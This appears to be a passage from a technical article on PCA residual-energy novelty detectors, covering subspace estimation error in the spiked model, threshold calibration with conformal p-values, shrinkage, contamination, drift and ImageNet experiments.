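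The rest of this section uses an example with p = 1,000 and N = 100, in which ten directions have variance 1,001 and the other 990 have variance 1. The effective rank is 11,000/1,001, or about 11, and r/N is 0.11, so the covariance error is roughly a third of the largest eigenvalue. That is usable by the standards of covariance estimation, but a third of 1,001 is more than 300, and the residual test operates where the variance is 1. An error bound relative to the largest eigenvalue therefore doesn't show how accurately the low-variance directions are estimated.

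The bound becomes even looser when the error is carried through to the leakage. For Gaussian data, Reiss and Wahl's simplest bound on the expected leakage is 4 × (total variance)² / (N × gap), which is 4,840 in this case, while the actual leakage is about 99. They derive sharper bounds, partly because the simple ones fail even when all the eigenvalues are equal.

Stojnic replaces the unknown constants in the covariance error with an exact value for Gaussian data with a general covariance matrix, as p and N grow in a fixed ratio. For pure noise of variance 1, the limit is γ + 2√γ, where γ is the dimension ratio p/N. The error is 3 when N = p, 1.9 when N = 2p and 0.21 when N = 100p, so an engineer can calculate how much doubling the sample would reduce it. Stojnic's simulations agree closely with the limits at sizes in the thousands, the range of many networks' feature vectors. However, the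 limit gives the error along the worst direction, and calculating the leakage requires the angle of each estimated eigenvector.

### The spiked model

Statisticians usually compute these angles in the spiked model. Every direction has noise variance 1, and a few also have extra variance ℓ, so their eigenvalues are 1 + ℓ. As p and N grow with γ fixed, Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give the squared cosine of the angle between a true strong direction and its estimate:

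cos² = (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ) if ℓ > √γ, and 0 otherwise.

Their result does not require Gaussian data. It does require finite fourth moments and noise that is independent from one coordinate to the next.

Below the threshold ℓ = √γ, the estimated direction is asymptotically perpendicular to the true one and carries no information about it. With γ = 10, for example, a direction's extra variance must exceed about 3.2 before the sample covariance contains any information about that direction. Above the threshold, the estimate improves as ℓ increases but never becomes exact. According to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, the estimate converges to the true direction only if γ tends to zero, so collecting more samples does not help if the number of dimensions grows at the same rate.

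*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse PCA* (2026) lists this inconsistency of eigenvectors as the least recognised of three effects. Another is an upward bias in the leading eigenvalues. A sample eigenvalue above the threshold tends to (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) instead of 1 + ℓ, because the fitted direction picks up noise that happens to align with it.

The remaining effect is that the noise eigenvalues spread out. Their true value is 1, but the nonzero sample values range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². At γ = 10 this range is 4.7 to 17.3, and about 90% of the sample eigenvalues are zero. A plot of the sample eigenvalues therefore shows a falling curve that looks like structure even when the data are pure noise. At γ = 0.5, where all the eigenvalues are positive, the range is 0.09 to 2.9. The Mahalanobis distance would weight a direction at the bottom of that range almost twelve times too heavily.

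### Leakage and the M/N rule

Suppose an estimated direction makes an angle θ with the true one. The variance along it is 1 + ℓ cos²θ, compared with 1 + ℓ along the true direction. Total variance stays the same, so the difference ends up in the residuals of new inputs:

leakage = ℓ(1 − cos²θ) = γ(ℓ + 1)/(ℓ + γ).

Reiss and Wahl's general formula for the excess risk reduces to the same sum, ℓ(1 − cos²θ) over the retained directions, when the tail eigenvalues are all equal. For γ = 10 the numbers are:

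| Extra variance ℓ | cos² | Angle | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90° | 1 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 48° | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 18° | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 6° | 9.9 |

*For ℓ = 1, which is below the threshold, the entire extra variance leaks.*

Although stronger directions are easier to estimate, they leak more variance here. The angle shrinks as ℓ grows, but the remaining error applies to a larger variance, and the product of the two approaches γ. An engineer who checks only the angles could conclude that a subspace within 6 degrees of the truth is good enough, even though each of its directions leaks ten times the noise variance.

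Together, M strong directions leak about Mγ = Mp/N of energy into the residual. The tail sum is p − M, or nearly p, so the mean residual energy of held-out nominal data rises by a fraction of about M/N. Training residuals fall by about the same fraction, because each leading sample eigenvalue exceeds the true one by γ(1 + ℓ)/ℓ, which is close to γ, while the total variance of the sample is correct on average.

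Ordinary regression behaves the same way. When the retained directions are strong, fitting the subspace amounts to predicting each coordinate of the input from the same M scores. Fitting M coefficients to N points reduces the error on those points by a fraction M/N and raises the error on new points by a fraction M/(N − M − 1). The two fractions are nearly equal when M is much smaller than N. Estimating the mean has about the same effect on both errors as adding one more direction.

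### What leakage does to the threshold

In the case with p = 1,000, N = 100 and M = 10, γ is 10 and ℓ is 1,000. Each direction leaks 9.91, and the ten together leak 99.

| | Mean residual energy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact subspace | 990 | 44 |
| Estimated subspace, training data | 890 | 58 |
| Estimated subspace, held-out nominal data | 1,089 | 66 |

*Gaussian data. Estimating the mean as well would move the two estimated means to about 880 and 1,100.*

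The spread on held-out data is larger than with the exact subspace because leakage is concentrated in ten residual directions. It raises their variance from 1 to about 11, so these ten contribute more to the fluctuations than the other 980 combined. On training data, the spread arises instead because the estimated subspace tilts towards samples with extreme scores, which leaves them with smaller residuals than the rest.

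The 95th percentile of the training residuals is about 984. A threshold set there is more than one and a half standard deviations below the mean residual for new nominal inputs, so the monitor flags about 95% of them. The theoretical threshold from the previous section, 1,064, gives 5% false alarms with the exact subspace but about 63% with the estimated one, so it is also unusable.

More samples close the gap quickly. The following rates are for a threshold at the 95th percentile of the training residuals:

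| N | Training mean | Held-out mean | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 890 | 1,089 | 95% |
| 300 | 957 | 1,023 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 989 | 991 | 5.5% |

The M/N rule does not contain the dimension p, but for fixed M and N, leakage has a larger effect relative to the noise as p grows. The residual energy of p independent noise terms fluctuates by a fraction of about √(2/p), so leakage shifts the mean by (M/N)√(p/2) times the standard deviation of the residual energy under the exact subspace. With M = 10, keeping this shift below half a standard deviation requires about 450 samples for p = 1,000 and about 4,500 for p = 100,000.

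This is why the literature on PCA can seem more reassuring than the table. Reiss and Wahl conclude that, under broad conditions, the error from estimating the subspace is negligible compared with the error that even the best subspace leaves. *High-probability bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA* (2019) notes that users often only need the estimated subspace's reconstruction error to be within a constant factor of the optimal one's. An increase from 990 to 1,089 is a minor loss for compression, but for detection that 10% is more than twice the normal fluctuation of the score.

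Choosing a new threshold on held-out nominal data restores the false-alarm rate but not the sensitivity. With the exact subspace, a novel input needs an energy of about 157 outside the subspace for the monitor to detect it 95% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. With the subspace estimated from 100 samples and the correct threshold of about 1,204, it needs about 230.

Increasing M to try to absorb the leakage makes the training residuals even less informative. Sample eigenvectors beyond the tenth are almost pure noise. Including another one removes up to 17 units from the mean training residual, because it was chosen to fit those samples, but only about 1 unit from the held-out residual. When M reaches the rank limit, the training residuals are all zero, but the mean held-out residual energy is still about 1,000.

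### Tails that are not flat

All these figures are large-sample approximations for Gaussian data with equal tail eigenvalues, but real tail eigenvalues are unequal. *MaRS* (2026) examined network features for MIDOG, a collection of microscope images of tumours, and found that over 90% of the residual variance lay in fewer than a third of the residuals' principal components. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also found that the eigenvalues of deep features fall rapidly, and attributes this to neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to draw the features of each class together around a single point.

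The M/N rule survives an uneven tail if the retained eigenvalues are far above it. To first order, and for Gaussian data, a retained direction j picks up an error along each tail direction k that adds

λ_j λ_k / (N(λ_j − λ_k))

to the leakage. When λ_j is much larger than λ_k, this is close to λ_k/N. Summed over the tail, it gives the tail sum divided by N for each retained direction, whatever the shape of the tail. Take the uneven tail of the previous section, with ten eigenvalues of 50 and 980 of 0.5. It also adds up to 990, and ten retained directions of variance 1,001 leak about 102 instead of 99.

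The effect on false alarms is much smaller, though. With the uneven tail, the residual energy of nominal data has a standard deviation of about 225 instead of 44, so the same leakage is less than half a standard deviation. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores flags roughly 20% of new nominal inputs, compared with 95% for the flat tail. For a given tail sum, equal eigenvalues give the least variable score, so a small bias increases false alarms most when the tail is flat. The larger fluctuations of the uneven tail also hide more novel inputs, even when the subspace is known exactly.

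If the eigenvalues decline smoothly with no gap at M, the first-order formula breaks down because λ_j − λ_k in the denominator can be close to zero. Reiss and Wahl's bounds cover this case by capping each direction's contribution. A retained direction j contributes at most λ_j − λ_{M+1}, so directions with eigenvalues just above λ_{M+1} may be estimated badly and still add little to the nominal residuals. Without a gap, the designer has no natural choice of M, but the exact choice also affects the nominal residuals less.

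For images and other sampled fields, p also depends on the resolution, which the designer can raise without collecting more examples. In *On the Numerical Approximation of the Karhunen-Loève Expansion for Random Fields*, Griebel, Li and Rieger (2024) separate the error in a KL expansion computed from measurements into three parts, which come from truncating the expansion, having finitely many samples and using a finite grid. A finer grid reduces the grid error but enlarges the covariance matrix that must be estimated from the same samples. They control the sampling error by assuming that distant points are only weakly correlated. In smooth fields the larger matrix does limited harm, because neighbouring pixels nearly repeat each other and add little to the tail sum. For these fields, p/N exaggerates the difficulty of estimation, and the effective rank describes it better.

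### Network features

Suppose a network's late layer produces p = 2,048 features. With N = 200,000 nominal inputs, γ is about 0.01 and the threshold for finding a direction is an extra variance of 0.1. Even if the subspace retains M = 1,000 strong directions, the residuals shift by only M/N = 0.5%, compared with a normal fluctuation of 4.4% for a flat tail of 1,048 dimensions, so training and held-out residuals are nearly interchangeable. The shift can be somewhat larger if many retained directions are weak, because for γ below 1 the leakage of a single direction peaks at the threshold. Its peak value is √γ, which here is ten times the leakage of a strong direction.

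With N = 200, γ is about 10 and the threshold is 3.2. The samples span at most 199 dimensions, so they cannot determine a 1,000-dimensional subspace, though software may still return one. A standard eigenvector routine applied to the 2,048-by-2,048 sample covariance returns 2,048 perpendicular vectors. If an engineer keeps the first 1,000, at least 801 of them have eigenvalues that are zero apart from rounding, and their order has nothing to do with the data. Every training residual is then zero, and the monitor needlessly ignores deviations along the kept directions, which make up about half of the feature space.

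Smaller subspaces are possible but have drawbacks. If the retained directions are strong, the regression formula predicts that training residuals halve and held-out residuals double at M = 100. At M = 10, it predicts that training residuals fall by 5% and held-out residuals rise by 5%, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations for a flat tail.

The theory probably understates the problem for classifiers with many classes, because the spiked model assumes that there are few strong directions compared with N. After neural collapse, most of the variation in the features lies between classes, so a network with 1,000 classes can have up to 999 strong directions. A sample of 200 inputs misses at least 800 of these classes. An ordinary input from a missing class can then have a large residual because nothing in the sample pointed in its direction. The formulas also assume that the samples are independent.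 Two hundred consecutive frames from one camera may contain little more information than a few separate photographs, so N should be set below 200 in that case.

### Detectors built on estimated subspaces

Radar and sonar engineers faced this problem long before it arose for neural networks. *Convergence of Structured Quadratic Forms With Application to Theoretical Performances* (Combernoux, Pascal and colleagues, 2015) studies a test closely related to the residual test. An antenna array receives a possible target and strong interference, such as jamming, that occupies a few directions. The engineer estimates those directions from target-free recordings, projects them out and looks for the target in what remains. As in the residual test, the estimated subspace contains the background.

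Earlier work found that filters projecting out M interference directions lose about 3 decibels of signal-to-noise ratio, a factor of two, with 2M recordings. A filter based on the full covariance of p sensors needs 2p recordings. With M = 10 and p = 1,000, these rules give 20 and 2,000 recordings. Projecting out a few directions therefore needs far less data, and the amount doesn't depend on p.

The figure of 20 samples does not apply to a novelty monitor, because a radar engineer knows what the target looks like and tests one direction, whereas the residual test adds up the energy in all 990 directions outside the subspace. Leakage raises the noise variance in a typical residual direction from 1 to about 1 + M/N, or 1.1 at N = 100. At that variance, a two-sided test of one coefficient with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% has a rate of about 6%. The total residual energy has the same 10%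 bias but varies little around its mean, so its false-alarm rate at the theoretical threshold rises from 5% to about 63%.

The earlier results assumed that the target's direction was perpendicular to the interference. Combernoux and colleagues drop this assumption and derive the loss in the spiked model as a function of the number of recordings and the distance between target and interference. Their formula improves on the older ones most when the target is close to the interference. For a monitor, the analogous case is a novel input that lies mostly inside the nominal subspace. Its residual is already small, so errors in the subspace affect its detection more than that of an input well outside.

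The loss in performance from limited data can sometimes be calculated exactly, without letting p and N grow. In *Adaptive subspace detectors*, McWhorter, Scharf and Kraut (2001) consider signals in a known subspace and noise with an unknown covariance. They decompose each detector into the statistics it would use if the covariance were known and three further independent random variables, which account for the loss from limited training data. A designer can include those variables when calculating the threshold. However, their detectors are designed for a specified set of signals, which a novelty monitor doesn't have.

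In *The Performance of a Matched Subspace Detector*, Asendorf and Nadakuditi (2013) analyse detectors whose subspace is estimated from limited, noisy data. They show that estimation errors make the usual plug-in detector, which treats the estimated subspace as exact, perform worse than an oracle that knows the true subspace. They use random matrix theory to predict how accurate each estimated direction is from its strength, the dimension and the number of samples, and then use these predictions to derive a new detector that avoids some of the loss. They also calculate the detection and false-alarm rates of the plug-in and new detectors. They prove that the sample size and signal strength determine a critical number of informative components, and that using more than this number reduces performance. Simulations on systems of moderate size support the large-sample predictions.

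A matched subspace detector scores the energy inside a small subspace that holds the signal to be detected, so an extra direction that contains only noise adds noise to the score without adding signal. In a residual test, the subspace holds the nominal data, and retaining one useless direction out of 1,000 removes only about a thousandth of the energy of a typical novel input. Omitting a strong nominal direction does far more harm, because its whole variance enters the residual. In the case with ten directions of variance 1,001, leaving one out would double the mean residual energy of nominal inputs. A designer who is unsure about M therefore has reason to choose a larger value, as long as the threshold does not come from the training residuals.

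## Setting the threshold and repairing the estimate

In the case with N = 100, the false-alarm rate reached 95% because the designer set the threshold on the same samples used to fit the subspace. Setting it on held-out nominal data solves this problem for any residual distribution, but doesn't make the subspace more accurate. Neither does shrinkage, the best-known correction for a sample covariance.

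### Calibration by ranks

Suppose the designer fits the subspace on N nominal samples and keeps m others aside. The monitor computes the residual energy of each held-out sample once. For a new input, it counts the held-out scores at least as large as the new one and computes

p-value = (1 + count) / (m + 1).

The detector flags an input if its p-value is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains this method, called conformal calibration, and presents a software package that applies it to any anomaly score.

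The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out samples and a new nominal input is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so it falls among the top k with probability k/(m + 1). This argument doesn't depend on the eigenvalues or the accuracy of the subspace. In the N = 100 case, a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of about 1,260, whereas Markov's inequality gives 99,000 even with the exact subspace.

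With m held-out samples, the p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1), so a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 samples and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. At the 1% setting, a monitor with 99 samples flags an input only if its residual exceeds all of theirs, and a monitor with fewer samples never flags anything.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an "unlucky" set can give a higher rate on every future batch. With 99 calibration samples, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point. About one set in seven gives a rate above 2%, and one in twenty above 3%. With 999 samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

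Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid, with a chosen probability, for the particular calibration set in use, though these can reduce detection power somewhat. A simple version keeps the largest of the m held-out scores as the threshold and increases m. The chance that more than 1% of nominal inputs exceed this threshold is 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at m = 299.

A monitor that tests many inputs needs more held-out data. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs a day, ten of them novel, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the day's p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/10,000, and flags those k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still limits this rate on average, even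 though all the p-values depend on the same held-out scores. But to find ten novel inputs at α = 10%, it needs p-values near 0.0001 and therefore about 9,000 held-out samples. With 999 samples, at least 100 inputs would have to reach the minimum p-value of 0.001 before the procedure flagged any.

Even a large calibration set has few scores in the extreme tail. If a fraction u of nominal inputs score higher than a given input, the expected number of higher scores in a held-out set of m samples is mu. *Beyond Validity* treats this number as the real measure of calibration information, since the relative error of the p-value is about 1/√(mu). With m = 10,000 and u = 0.001, mu is 10 and the error is about 30%.

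### Dividing the samples between subspace and threshold

Calibration cannot recover the sensitivity lost to leakage because, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, its guarantee does not depend on the quality of the score. Even a random score would satisfy the guarantee, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch only 1% of novel inputs.

Holding out samples to set the threshold leaves fewer for estimating the subspace. The table shows this trade-off for 200 nominal samples and a target of 5%, with the same ten strong and 990 weak directions as before.

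| Samples for the subspace | Samples for the threshold | Novel energy needed for 95% detection | Chance that the actual false-alarm rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 19 | 186 | 14% |
| 141 | 59 | 200 | 6% |
| 101 | 99 | 229 | 2.5% |

*Gaussian data. The energy column assumes a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With the exact subspace, the required energy is 157.*

Moving 80 samples from estimating the subspace to setting the threshold raises the required energy by about a quarter but makes the false-alarm rate much more predictable. If the target rate were 1%, the designer would have to hold out at least 99 of the 200 samples. A larger M favors keeping more samples for the subspace estimate, because leakage grows with M/N.

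Cross-conformal calibration uses every sample for both fitting and calibration. The designer divides the samples into K groups, which can be as small as one sample each, and scores each group with a subspace fitted on the others. The method also depends less on one random split, which *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) identifies as a source of unstable results. However, the guarantee is weaker because new inputs are scored with a different subspace from those used in calibration. By the M/N rule, subspaces fitted on fewer samples leak more, so the calibration scores and the threshold should usually be slightly too high.

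### What shrinkage can change

Chen, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *SCOPE*, review estimators that correct the excessive spread of the sample eigenvalues. The best known is Ledoit and Wolf's linear shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance Ĉ with

(1 − t)Ĉ + tνI.

Here ν is the average eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix, and t is a number between 0 and 1 that designers usually choose to minimise the expected squared error.

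In the case with N = 100, ν is about 11. With t = 0.1, a leading sample eigenvalue of 1,011 becomes 911, and the hundreds of zero eigenvalues become 1.1. The Mahalanobis distance can now be computed, which the zeros had prevented, and it no longer gives huge weight to directions with underestimated variance.

The residual score does not change at all. If φ̂ is an eigenvector of Ĉ with eigenvalue λ̂, then

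[(1 − t)Ĉ + tνI] φ̂ = [(1 − t)λ̂ + tν] φ̂,

so φ̂ is also an eigenvector of the shrunk matrix. For t below 1, the new eigenvalue increases with the old one, which keeps the eigenvectors in the same order. The leading M are therefore the same, and so is the residual energy of every input. Shrinkage can affect a residual monitor only if the designer uses the shrunk eigenvalues to choose M or to calculate a theoretical threshold.

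Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each eigenvalue by a different amount but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Some linear methods rotate the eigenvectors because they shrink towards a matrix other than a multiple of the identity. Chen and colleagues list one target in which all pairs of variables have the same correlation and another that combines a single common factor with independent noise. Such a target improves the estimated subspace only if the true covariance resembles it.

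Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T^2 in High Dimensions*, look for the best way to weight a fixed set of estimated eigenvectors. Let t̂_k be the projection of the centred input onto the k-th one. Their statistic is

T² = Σ f(λ̂_k) t̂_k², over all k.

Setting f(λ̂) = 1/λ̂ gives the Mahalanobis distance. A step function that is 0 for the M largest eigenvalues and 1 for the rest gives the residual energy. Robinson and Latimer derive the function f that maximises the detection rate for Gaussian data as p and N grow with p/N below 1. For other data with tails no heavier than Gaussian, the same function maximises a lower bound on the detection rate. They only outline the case p > N.

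The best f depends on where anomalies lie, and the designer has to make an assumption about this because they cannot determine it from a single test input. Robinson and Latimer consider two assumptions, that anomalies are equally likely in every direction and that they vary in the same way as the nominal data. In simulations with p = 200, N = 300 and equally likely directions, their method's advantage grew as the nominal variances became more unequal. They report up to 50% more power than leading alternatives at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

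Their results on real data were less favourable. Fourteen radio sensors in a laboratory recorded 182 signal strengths every half second, and the task was to detect human activity using 200 to 300 reference samples. The version that assumed anomalies vary like nominal data roughly tied with Ledoit and Wolf's 2022 nonlinear shrinkage method, which makes no assumption about anomalies. The version that assumed anomalies are equally likely in every direction did worse than several competitors with 200 reference samples. A designer with no examples of anomalies therefore has little reason to prefer the specialised method.

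Estimation error has a similar cost when a monitor looks for a lasting change instead of judging each input separately. Malinas, Song and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection*, analyse a detector that knows the nominal Gaussian distribution and estimates the new one from a window of recent inputs. It adds up the evidence for a change, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches b. In the high-dimensional limit, the worst-case average delay is about

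b / [p(D − D̂)].

D measures the difference between the new and nominal distributions per dimension, and D̂ measures the difference between the new distribution and its estimate. If D̂ is half of D, the delay doubles. Nonlinear shrinkage minimises D̂ among estimators that keep the sample eigenvectors. The average time to a false alarm is at least e^b however poor the estimate is, so here too the error reduces detection power rather than causing more false alarms. This guarantee requires knowing the nominal distribution exactly, which a residual monitor with few samples does not.

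### Changes that move the subspace

Bringing the estimated directions closer to the true ones requires more data or an assumption about the true directions. Sparse PCA assumes that each leading direction involves only a few of the p inputs and sets the other entries to zero. If a direction involves 50 of 1,000 inputs and the method identifies them correctly, the direction's leakage at N = 100 falls from about 10 to about 0.5. The sparsity assumption is plausible for a factory in which each disturbance affects a few sensors, but harder to justify for a network's feature vector. For images and other fields, an estimator can instead assume that the directions are smooth and average over neighbouring positions.

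Pooling data from similar systems increases N. Suppose five machines each provide 100 nominal samples and vary in the same ten directions. If the designer subtracts each machine's mean from its samples before pooling them, the leakage falls from 99 to about 20. The error in each machine's mean still adds about 10. If the machines vary in different directions, a shared subspace of ten directions can miss some of them, and the variance along the missed directions goes into the residual.

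Pooling can also supply calibration data, but a designer who wants a guarantee for a new product category must count categories rather than images. Thai and Nguyen (2026) study this problem in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, using residuals computed on the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for a new category with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent categories, even if none of them produces a false alarm. The same calculation gave 299 samples above for a target of 1%, and it gives 14 categories for a target of 20%.

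Thai and Nguyen's two main datasets, MVTec and VisA, contain only 15 and 12 categories of industrial products. In all 960 configurations they tried, the category-level procedure returned a threshold at which the monitor never raises an alarm. When they counted images as independent samples, they obtained usable thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, depending on the datasets. Those thresholds are valid only for the mixture of categories that supplied the images.

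### Choosing M

A scree plot shows the sample eigenvalues in descending order. The designer looks for an elbow, where the eigenvalues stop falling steeply and begin to decline slowly, and keeps the directions before it. In the case with N = 100, the elbow is obvious because the tenth eigenvalue is about 1,000 and the eleventh about 17. Features whose eigenvalues decline smoothly have no elbow.

An explained-variance rule keeps enough directions to account for a fixed share of the total variance, and the number it keeps can depend heavily on that share. In the same example, an 80% rule keeps nine directions and omits a strong one, while a 90% rule keeps the correct ten. A 95% rule keeps about 34 because the sample noise eigenvalues are far larger than their true value of 1. The extra 24 directions do little harm if the threshold is set on held-out data.

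A test against noise keeps only the eigenvalues above the largest that pure noise would produce. In this example the limit is 17.3, and the test keeps exactly the ten strong directions. It assumes the noise variance is equal in every direction. Parallel analysis relaxes this assumption. It shuffles each coordinate separately across the samples, which destroys the correlations but keeps the individual variances, and then recomputes the eigenvalues. Both tests identify directions that the data can support, but they cannot show whether removing those directions will help detect novel inputs.

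The designer can't choose M from held-out nominal data either. Every added direction removes some energy, so the mean held-out residual falls steadily as M grows and has no minimum to aim for. A better criterion is how large a simulated deviation must be for the monitor to detect it, although this depends on which deviations the designer simulates. This comparison needs samples separate from the calibration set, because calibration scores used to choose M are no longer exchangeable with the scores of new inputs.

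Murphy and colleagues call the choice of dimensions "a stark weakness" of FINDER. They choose M partly from scree plots and partly from the user's intuition about the data, and their experiments use 5 directions for 146 blood proteins and 29 for satellite images. Some versions also require a dimension for the part of the residual space they keep, and performance shows no clear pattern as that number varies. FINDER's users can compare settings by their results because it is a classifier with labelled examples of both classes, but users of a novelty monitor usually have no novel examples on which to test settings.

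### Novel samples in the nominal data

Nominal data often come from a running system, and some samples may contain unnoticed faults. PCA gives such samples extra influence because it works with squared deviations.

Suppose that 5 of the 100 nominal samples share a novel deviation perpendicular to the ten strong directions, with an energy of 230, which the monitor would otherwise detect 95% of the time. These samples add 0.05 × 0.95 × 230, or about 11, to the variance along that direction. The spiked-model formulas then give a sample eigenvalue of about 23 and a squared cosine of about 0.48 between the estimated and true directions.

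The contaminated direction ranks eleventh, so it stays in the residual when M is fixed at 10. If M is 11 or more, the subspace absorbs about half the energy of every later input with the same deviation, and the detection rate for such inputs falls from 95% to roughly 50%. The test against noise would also keep this direction in the subspace, because 23 is above the limit of 17.3. Raising M to avoid omitting a nominal direction therefore also raises the risk of including a contaminated one.

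Novel samples in the held-out data can raise the threshold. With 99 held-out samples and a target of 1%, if a novel sample has the largest residual, that residual becomes the threshold, and the monitor misses every novel input with a smaller one. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) notes that outliers in the data break exchangeability and remove the guarantee. It proposes looking for outliers within a dataset by computing each sample's p-value from the other samples. This can still find suspicious samples, but without a guaranteed error rate.

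Deleting the samples with the highest scores creates a different error. If a designer removes the top 2% of the held-out scores and all of those samples were nominal, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gives about 3%. It is safer to remove a sample only when an inspection finds a fault.

Robust estimators limit the influence of bad samples without identifying them first. In *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026) consider Gaussian data in which an adversary may arbitrarily change up to a fraction ε of the samples, with ε below 1/32. For N = 100, that means at most three samples. They prove a lower bound on the worst-case expected squared error of any covariance estimator. One part of the bound depends on the sample size and on what the designer can assume about the covariance, such as sparsity.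 The other part is of order ε² and does not shrink as N grows. Their estimator comes within a factor of about log²(1/ε) of this bound.

More data therefore cannot fully compensate for a constant share of bad samples. The ordinary sample covariance has no such limit on its error, since one sufficiently extreme sample can change it by any amount. The result bounds the error in the whole covariance matrix, and the error's effect on the subspace again depends on the gap between λ_M and λ_{M+1}.

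### When nominal conditions drift

Rank calibration fails when new nominal inputs come from a different distribution than the held-out ones. The residual energy is especially sensitive to small changes that affect every direction, because it adds them together. In the N = 100 case, with the threshold correctly set for 5% false alarms, a 10% rise in the noise variance increases the false-alarm rate to about 39%. A 10% fall would nearly eliminate false alarms but make novel inputs harder to detect.

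Thai and Nguyen measured this effect on images. They calibrated their monitor on four clean images per product, then tested it on images with added noise that had a standard deviation of 5% of the brightness range. The false-alarm rate on MVTec was 34% instead of the intended 20%, while the rate on VisA was below the target. The direction of the error therefore depends on the data, so a fixed safety margin cannot correct for it.

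Exchangeability can also fail without any lasting drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that measurements taken over time usually depend on their neighbours. If a designer randomly splits a video's frames between fitting the subspace and setting the threshold, almost every held-out frame has a near-copy among those used for fitting. The held-out residuals are then too small, which makes the threshold too low. Holding out whole recordings, preferably from different days, avoids this.

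The p-values can also reveal drift. While the data are exchangeable, the p-values of nominal inputs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Conformal martingales, which Hennhöfer and colleagues also describe, accumulate evidence that this is no longer true. They cannot distinguish a harmless change in lighting from a real fault, since both change the distribution of the residuals. A designer can recalibrate on recent inputs, but someone has to check that those inputs are nominal. Otherwise, a slowly growing fault becomes part of the reference data, and the monitor stops flagging it.

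## Experiments with the plain residual score on trained networks

Only tests with real novel inputs can measure a residual monitor's detection rate. Many of these tests have used image classifiers, whose training sets are large enough to estimate the subspace accurately.

### ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested the residual score in 2022 as a baseline for their own method, ViM, which combines the residual with the class scores. Their nominal data was ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted the subspace to the features of 200,000 random training images and kept 1,000 directions if the network had more than 1,500 features, or 512 otherwise. One of their two main networks, the convolutional network BiT, has 2,048 features, far fewer than the number of images. This matches the large-sample case worked out earlier, so sampling error had little effect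 on the results.

The usual version in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) subtracts the mean of the nominal features. Wang and colleagues instead subtract the point at which all the class scores are zero, or as close to zero as the features allow. The matrix they decompose then equals the covariance matrix plus a term for the offset between the mean and the new origin. If the offset is large, one of the leading eigenvectors points roughly along it, and the subspace contains most of it. Using one direction in a thousand for the offset should change the score little, but they do not report results for both versions.

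The experiments used four sets of novel images. The table shows AUROCs for BiT, in percent. The softmax score, the standard baseline, is the highest class probability. The Mahalanobis distance is measured to the nearest class mean.

| Novel images | Mean residual length | Residual | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (images of patterns) | 8.16 | 97.66 | 79.80 | 97.33 |
| ImageNet-O (images selected to fool a classifier) | 5.16 | 81.57 | 57.12 | 80.37 |
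| OpenImage-O (varied photographs from Flickr) | 5.04 | 80.58 | 84.16 | 83.10 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 4.65 | 76.76 | 87.92 | 85.70 |
| Average | | 84.14 | 77.25 | 86.62 |

The residual score clearly beats softmax on average, but it loses on two of the four sets. It also benefits from the inclusion of ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a classifier had given them high confidence. This selection puts any confidence score at a disadvantage. Without ImageNet-O, the averages are 85.0% for the residual and 84.0% for softmax.

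At the threshold that accepts 95% of nominal images, the residual test misses 11% of the Texture images and 80% of the iNaturalist images, which show plants. A designer who had tested the monitor only on Texture would have greatly overestimated its ability to detect novel plants.

### Do novel images leave the subspace?

The theory predicts that the score works when novelty lies outside the principal subspace. The BiT results are consistent with this, since the four sets rank in the same order by mean residual length and by AUROC. But this is weak evidence because the score is the residual length, so a set with longer residuals will almost always have a higher AUROC.

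Other scores do well on the images with short residuals, which is better evidence that the blind spot inside the subspace occurs in a real network. On iNaturalist, softmax reaches 87.92%, and KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, reaches 92.95%. BiT therefore responds differently to these plants, but in ways that hardly affect the residual. Wang and colleagues suggest that recognising them requires fine distinctions between similar classes, which the residual score ignores.

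Texture is the opposite case. Wang and colleagues also tested NuSA, which scores an input by the angle between its features and the subspace that the last layer uses to compute class scores. NuSA reached 95.50% on Texture without fitting a subspace to nominal data. Much of what distinguishes these images must therefore lie in directions that don't affect BiT's answer. The residual score did slightly better on Texture and also beat NuSA on iNaturalist.

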